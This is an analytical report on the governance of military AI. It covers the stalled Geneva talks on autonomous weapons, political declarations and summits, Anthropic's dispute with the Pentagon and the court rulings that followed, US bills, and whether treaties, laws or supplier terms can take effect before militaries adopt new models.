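| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
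| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames Russia and the United States equally. But according to RBC-Ukraine's summary, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had dragged out the talks on purpose, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. In both accounts, Russia's objections decided the last changes. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

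The result is a mandate for the experts to work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty, as it did for the UN committee that produced the 2024 treaty on cybercrime. But that committee's mandate said from the start that the text would be a convention. Leaving the legal form undecided is a greater setback than the word "elaborate", because any one state can still insist in 2028 that the instrument should bind nobody.

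Even a protocol adopted in 2028 would come late. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect almost three years after it was adopted. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from about autumn 2031, and only to states that joined. By comparison, Russia's Molniya drone reached large-scale use in about 16 months.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months when they want one, and rejected an American proposal to spend five years settling the mandate. The landmine treaty supports her point about speed, since it moved quickly once its supporters left the CCW. But the states that cut down the September text are also the most likely to stay outside a fast treaty.

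### Declarations and summits

Governments have agreed on non-binding texts much faster. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the US State Department launched a political declaration on AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. They pledge to review AI systems for legality, test them throughout their use, train staff not to trust the output too readily, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The first version also asked states to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

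The declaration improves on the Geneva talks in one way, by defining military AI broadly enough to include decision-support systems. But it doesn't require states to report what they have done, and nobody checks whether they follow it.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the Hague summit. A similar number accepted a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, ended on 5 February 2026 with a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but not the United States or China. About three weeks later, American forces were using Maven to strike Iran.

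The falling number of signatories is weak evidence that states become less willing to accept rules as they adopt the technology. Over the same three years, the texts became more specific and the United States changed its government, either of which could have lowered the number. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than any other country, signed.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The easiest promise to make has been the narrowest one, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in Lima on 16 November 2024, and also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want or accepted any inspection.

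Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

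Bessent's version would be the broadest of these commitments because it would apply to target lists and campaign plans as well as weapons. But without a text, nobody can say what "involved" means or hold either government to the commitment. A few days later in Geneva, the American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still refused a binding treaty.

### Anthropic's two refusals

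Suppliers can also set rules through their terms of sale. Anthropic did so while military use of language models was still small. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

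The department accepted these terms for over a year. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides began to disagree that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services.

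Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

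The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the research chief, wrote that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant an offer to let officials call the company in real time and ask for an exception. Having to call a supplier during an operation is a problem for a commander, even if the supplier usually agrees. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

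Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he might declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and he declared it a supply chain risk. The department then spent seven months replacing Claude on its classified systems.

The terms OpenAI published for its deal let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so weakening Directive 3000.09 later would not loosen the terms. But the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so the clause may add very little to the Pentagon's own restrictions. In a memo to staff on the night he lost the contract, Amodei called the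 safeguards of OpenAI, a rival, "safety theater."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company provisionally on 26 March and in full on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

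The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned a 2018 law under which "any person" may be a risk if they could sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that this wording does not require bad intent, so training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the reason. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of a contract term, not its opinions.

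The courts also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the two restrictions as only contract terms, because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage". Both can be right, since a company that cannot change a delivered model can still train the next one differently. But Lin found that the refusals the government cited happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version built for national security work.

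Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Lawyers at the National Law Review think the reasoning could apply to any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

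On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The ban under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

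The cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to allow the two uses, so neither court had to decide whether the uses themselves were acceptable. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy from companies that allow them. A supplier's rule therefore lasts only while the buyer has no good alternative, which for Claude on classified networks was about 20 months.

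The June presidential memorandum closes off another way of limiting military AI by directing departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. It replaces a 2024 Biden memorandum that, the White House said, had loaded AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum rules out "unlawful" surveillance of Americans, the same limit the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

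### Bills in Congress

If contracts allow every lawful use, the limits depend on the law, and US law has few rules on autonomous weapons. Congress has mostly asked for reports. The 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also states as policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

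Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further. Besides limiting surveillance, the bill would stop the Department of Defense from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. It would write Anthropic's two refusals into law, which would remove the objection that a private company was setting military policy. Slotkin introduced it during the war with Iran, more than eight years after the military first fielded Maven.

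The bill may be better timed than that suggests. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true, a rule against killing without authorization would not take away any capability it now has. The Pentagon's resistance to Anthropic's terms suggests that it wants to keep the option of letting AI do so.

### The gap around decision support

Most of these attempts concern machines that attack without human approval. Maven and the language models that feed it fall outside such rules because an officer approves each strike.

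| Attempt | State of adoption at the time | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | No image-recognition programme | On US forces, with waivers | No |
| Revised directive, January 2023 | One US corps relying on Maven | On US forces, with waivers | No |
| Political declaration, 2023 | The same | No | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Language models newly on classified networks | No | Only for the use of nuclear weapons |
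| Anthropic's terms, to February 2026 | From first fielding to use by much of the department | By contract | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Maven in routine use | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Drones choosing targets in Ukraine | Undecided | Delegates cut the main provision in September |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not address the gap in the rules, since neither of the company's refusals applied to the reported use of Claude to find potential targets in Iran. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems entirely.

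There are reasons to leave decision support out of the rules. It is hard to write a rule on how carefully an officer must read a screen, and a ban on software that sorts intelligence would also ban much useful and harmless work. Negotiators who could not agree on a definition of autonomy in 13 years had reason to avoid a harder one. But the documented harm largely involves decision support, as with the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which people had approved.

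The Pentagon's guidance is moving toward a larger role for AI in targeting. In April the American military approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

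## Which measures fit the time available

A measure can be in place before the use it restricts only if it can be written within the adoption lag. Anthropic's two limits on Claude applied from the day the Pentagon signed its contract, whereas 13 years of talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons.

### How long rules take

The time a rule takes, like the lag between an AI advance and its use, depends on the dates chosen. Here it runs from the first formal proposal to the day the rule begins to apply.

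Treaties take longest. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a rule on blinding lasers in 1986, and the protocol took effect about twelve years later. Most of the years before 1995 were spent persuading governments to take the weapon seriously, and drafting took very little time. Doswald-Beck records that governments first negotiated the text in January 1995, in two working sessions, and that the chairman in Vienna set aside four half-days to finish it.

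The talks on autonomous weapons have also had few working days. Under the 2023 mandate, the expert group met for ten days a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The group's chair told a United Nations committee that it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then it had met for about 30 days over three years. More days would speed up the drafting but would not overcome Russia's objections.

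States can move faster if they leave the consensus system. Wan and colleagues describe a group of governments that began work on a cluster munitions treaty in 2007 with an agreed goal, a two-year deadline and the right to vote. The treaty gained 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China, and took effect in August 2010, about three and a half years after the first meeting.

Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for features of arms agreements that explain why states sign and then fail to ratify. The number of inspection provisions made no significant difference, so negotiators who weaken inspections to win members may gain little. They think domestic politics matters more. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI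 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), leaves out national defence. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, to take effect (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

The European Union's limits on live face recognition took nearly four years from proposal to application. The annual US defence bill usually takes less time, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to start debate on its version in July 2026. The bill was still unfinished in early December, six months after the committees approved their drafts.

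A ministry can act in months, as the Pentagon did in 1995 when it reversed its policy on blinding lasers less than four months after a Human Rights Watch report. Purchasing conditions can take a little longer. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, proposed a contract clause on AI in March 2026 and was still asking for comments on a new draft in June. A supplier's terms need no separate procedure because they are part of the contract.

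| Time | Rules | Software | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | Supplier's terms (at signing); US laser policy (under 4 months); GSA clause (over 3 months, then still a draft) | New Gemini model on GenAI.mil (8 weeks); DeepSeek R1 in Chinese military hospitals (2 months) | – |
| 6 months to 2 years | US defence bill (6 months, unfinished) | First language model for US military staff (18 months) | LUCAS, contract to combat (under a year); Molniya, first use to large scale (16 months) |
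| 2 to 6 years | Cluster munitions treaty (3½ years); EU limits on live face recognition (nearly 4 years) | Face recognition, routine use by Chinese police (about 4 years); Maven, first fielding (5 years) | V2U, from the release of YOLOv5 (about 5 years) |
| Over 10 years | Blinding laser protocol (12 years); autonomous weapons talks (13 years, unfinished) | Maven, routine use (over 12 years) | Major US weapon programmes (about 11 years) |

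Nobody can write a treaty between a model's release and its first fielding. Even the cluster munitions treaty, which was fast, took twice as long as the US military took to give its staff a language model. Machines that need new factories, crews and tests take longer to field, so a treaty could come before their routine use. Cheap drones are an exception, because a treaty first proposed when the Molniya appeared in battle would have come years after Russia was launching thousands a month. The comparison also understates how late rules arrive, because it measures a lag from when a capability appears but the time for a rule only from when somebody proposes one.

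### Rules that name a use

A rule can restrict either a level of capability or a use. A capability limit can go out of date while legislators debate it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, notes that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The European limits on face recognition took 45 months to apply. If a limit on the length of task a model may complete took as long, and the length the best models can manage doubled every seven months (about half the pace METR now measures), that length would grow more than 80-fold before the limit applied.

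2^(45/7) ≈ 86

By the time the limit applied, the best models would handle tasks 86 times as long as when someone proposed it.

A rule against attacking people without human approval doesn't become outdated in this way, because it also covers later models. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules of this kind into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Operators of other AI weapons would have to be able to supervise and stop them, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so it evidently thought such rules were compatible with fast adoption.

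A rule that names a use still needs to define its terms. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a "substantial" update to a model, but Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that it does not define the word. A developer who retrains a drone's software every few weeks might never trigger a review, even though the fiftieth version could behave quite differently from the first.

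Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any system that needs machine learning to work and uses it to choose targets or advise on the use of force, whether or not a person approves the attack. That test would cover Maven, which most current rules do not cover. The researchers would leave the technical standards to a standing forum of states, where they would be easier to revise than in a treaty. But membership would be voluntary, so a state that disliked a standard could leave.

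### Measures for each stage

| Stage | Measure | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before programme start | Ban on a use | Covers every later model | A state cheats, since software that ignores the ban looks the same from outside |
| Before programme start | Limit on research | No office or supplier depends on the work yet | Civilian developers do the same research |
| Release to first fielding | Supplier's access terms | Apply at signing | The buyer changes supplier or downloads open weights |
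| Release to first fielding | Testing | Finds faults before troops rely on the tool | Testers lack staff, or check a version that is already out of date |
| Release to first fielding | Purchasing conditions | Reach every company that wants the contract | The buyer waives or reverses them |
| After first fielding | Logs | Show whether software found a target | Secrecy keeps investigators from reading them |
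| After first fielding | Reports to legislators | Give outsiders dates and numbers | Officials classify them or report late |
| After first fielding | Incident exchange | One unit's mistake warns the others | Units hide mistakes, and states fear exposing weaknesses |
| After first fielding | Limits on scale | People and machines are easier to count than software is to inspect | An update lets piloted drones choose targets |

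Research limits are the hardest of these to design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would cap the computing power used in training or prohibit dangerous AI. Some experts think such treaties are infeasible in the short to medium term, and some proposals suggest that two states could agree sooner than many could. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry instead that governments will restrict publication and travel by civilian researchers to keep a military lead. A limit on a military's own weapon projects avoids much of this difficulty. The Pentagon applied one when it stopped its rifle-mounted laser at the prototype stage.

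Access terms can be set quickly but don't last. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that Chinese developers copy American models cheaply and remove their safeguards. He put the American lead at six to twelve months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If he is right, a supplier that refuses a use can withhold the capability for about a year at most, after which a buyer could use an unrestricted copy.

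Testing fits better into the time between release and fielding, provided that testers prepare before the model arrives. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security authorization, a check on whether software endangers a network, from evaluation of whether it does its job. They would speed up the first and keep the second as a separate requirement. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Testers could run the same comparison on each new version. But the Pentagon has missed its deadlines for setting up a testing sandbox and an evaluation team that Congress authorised. Testing also misses problems. The Patriot air defence system had been tested for decades when its batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew.

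Purchasing conditions can remove limits as easily as add them. The GSA's March draft of its AI contract clause would have required suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours and keep records for 90 days (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). It would also have overridden suppliers' own terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026) and let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. The June version dropped that broad licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

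Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" to be put into AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. The same Department of War memo told programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace quickly. Easily replaced parts weaken each supplier's bargaining position, but they could also make a model easier to remove if a law required it, which is the kind of easy correction Collingridge recommended.

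Once a system is in use, the priority is to find out what happened. A log of which software proposed each target could have shown whether Maven picked out the car in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody can tell how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct. The House defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. It would also speed up the deployment of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

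Exchange between states is much harder. Nearly 40% of the 128 arms agreements that Wan and colleagues examined have no oversight, and no new agreement in the 2000s included independent inspection. Recruiting inspectors would also be expensive. The Alva Myrdal Centre puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

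A limit on scale could restrict how many targets each reviewer approves, rather than the number of weapons. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% were marked in error, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

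37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours
37,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,200 hours

A ten-minute minimum would have required 30 times as much review time. A force could meet that minimum by assigning more reviewers or attacking fewer people, and an auditor could check the staffing records without inspecting the software.

### A model that can direct 200 drones

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases a model that can direct 200 drones at once. It divides the search area among the drones, proposes targets from their camera footage and sends replacements for any that are lost. It works well in a demonstration with good radio links.

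The United States has already started a programme. Swarm Forge, one of the projects in Hegseth's memo, brings elite units and technology companies together to test and scale new ways of fighting with AI. Armies without such a programme could still renounce this use without giving up much.

The table gives estimates of the remaining lag in months, based on the five parts of a lag and the earlier cases. The wartime estimates assume a war as urgent as Ukraine's.

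| Part | Peace | War | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fit | 12–36 | 6–18 | CJADC2's first usable software took 18 months; jamming adds work |
| Access | 1–7 | 0–2 | Gemini took 8 weeks to reach GenAI.mil; ChatGPT took 203 days |
| Approval | 12–24 | ½–2 | US security authorization takes 12–18 months; Ukrainian approval can take two weeks |
| Total to first fielding | 25–67 | 7–22 | |
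| Integration | 12–36 | 3–12 | Replacing Claude took 7 months during a war |
| Scale | 24–60 | 6–18 | Replicator delivered hundreds of systems in two years; the Molniya took 16 months |
| Total to routine use | 61–163 | 16–52 | |

In peacetime, first fielding would take about two to five and a half years, and routine use five to thirteen and a half. In wartime, first fielding would take seven months to two years, and routine use one and a half to four and a half years. These totals assume that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Engineers who work on several stages at once would finish sooner, and a failed test could add a year.

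Money could change the estimates for integration and scale. The Pentagon wants to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion. But $53.6 billion of the requested drone money needs a separate budget bill (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and Democrats are about to take control of both chambers of Congress. The department also plans to establish its Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, though support in Congress is doubtful (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). Without the money and the command, the longer peacetime figures become more likely.

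The next table compares these lags with the time each measure would need if somebody proposed it on the day the model was released. The Geneva talks have already started, so their entry assumes that states adopt a protocol at the end of 2028 and that it takes effect as quickly as the protocol on lasers did. "Yes" means that even a slow version of the measure would apply before the fastest adoption, and "no" means that even a fast version would apply only after the slowest adoption. The upper figures for directives and purchasing conditions are guesses.

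| Measure | Months needed | Before first fielding, peace | Before first fielding, war | Before routine use, peace | Before routine use, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's terms | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry directive | 1–12 | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Purchasing condition | 3–12 | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| National law | 6–45 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Treaty among willing states | 41 | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps |
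| Geneva protocol | 57 | Perhaps | No | Yes, barely | No |
| New treaty at the laser protocol's pace | 144 | No | No | Perhaps | No |

War affects which measures fit the time available more than any other assumption does. In peace, a national law or either of the faster treaties could come before routine use. In war, neither treaty could come before first fielding, and the Geneva protocol would also come after routine use had begun. Only measures that one ministry or company can adopt alone would reliably apply before the force depended on the model.

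A rule that applies in time may still not hold. Directive 3000.09 can be waived for urgent military need, which a war would create. Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often in future. A supplier's refusal would probably fail even in peacetime, because other companies or open-weight developers could match the model within a year, well before the earliest first fielding at 25 months. The treaty among willing states would bind the United States only if it joined.

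A standing rule that a person must approve every attack on people would already apply when the model came out. If all 200 drones found a target within ten minutes and each review took two minutes, the unit would need 40 reviewers to comply, or seven at Lavender's reported 20 seconds per review. The drones would also need a working radio link while they waited. Commanders short of staff and facing jammers would have strong reasons to shorten the review or drop it, so before the war began, the rule would have to set a minimum review time and the army would have to train enough reviewers.
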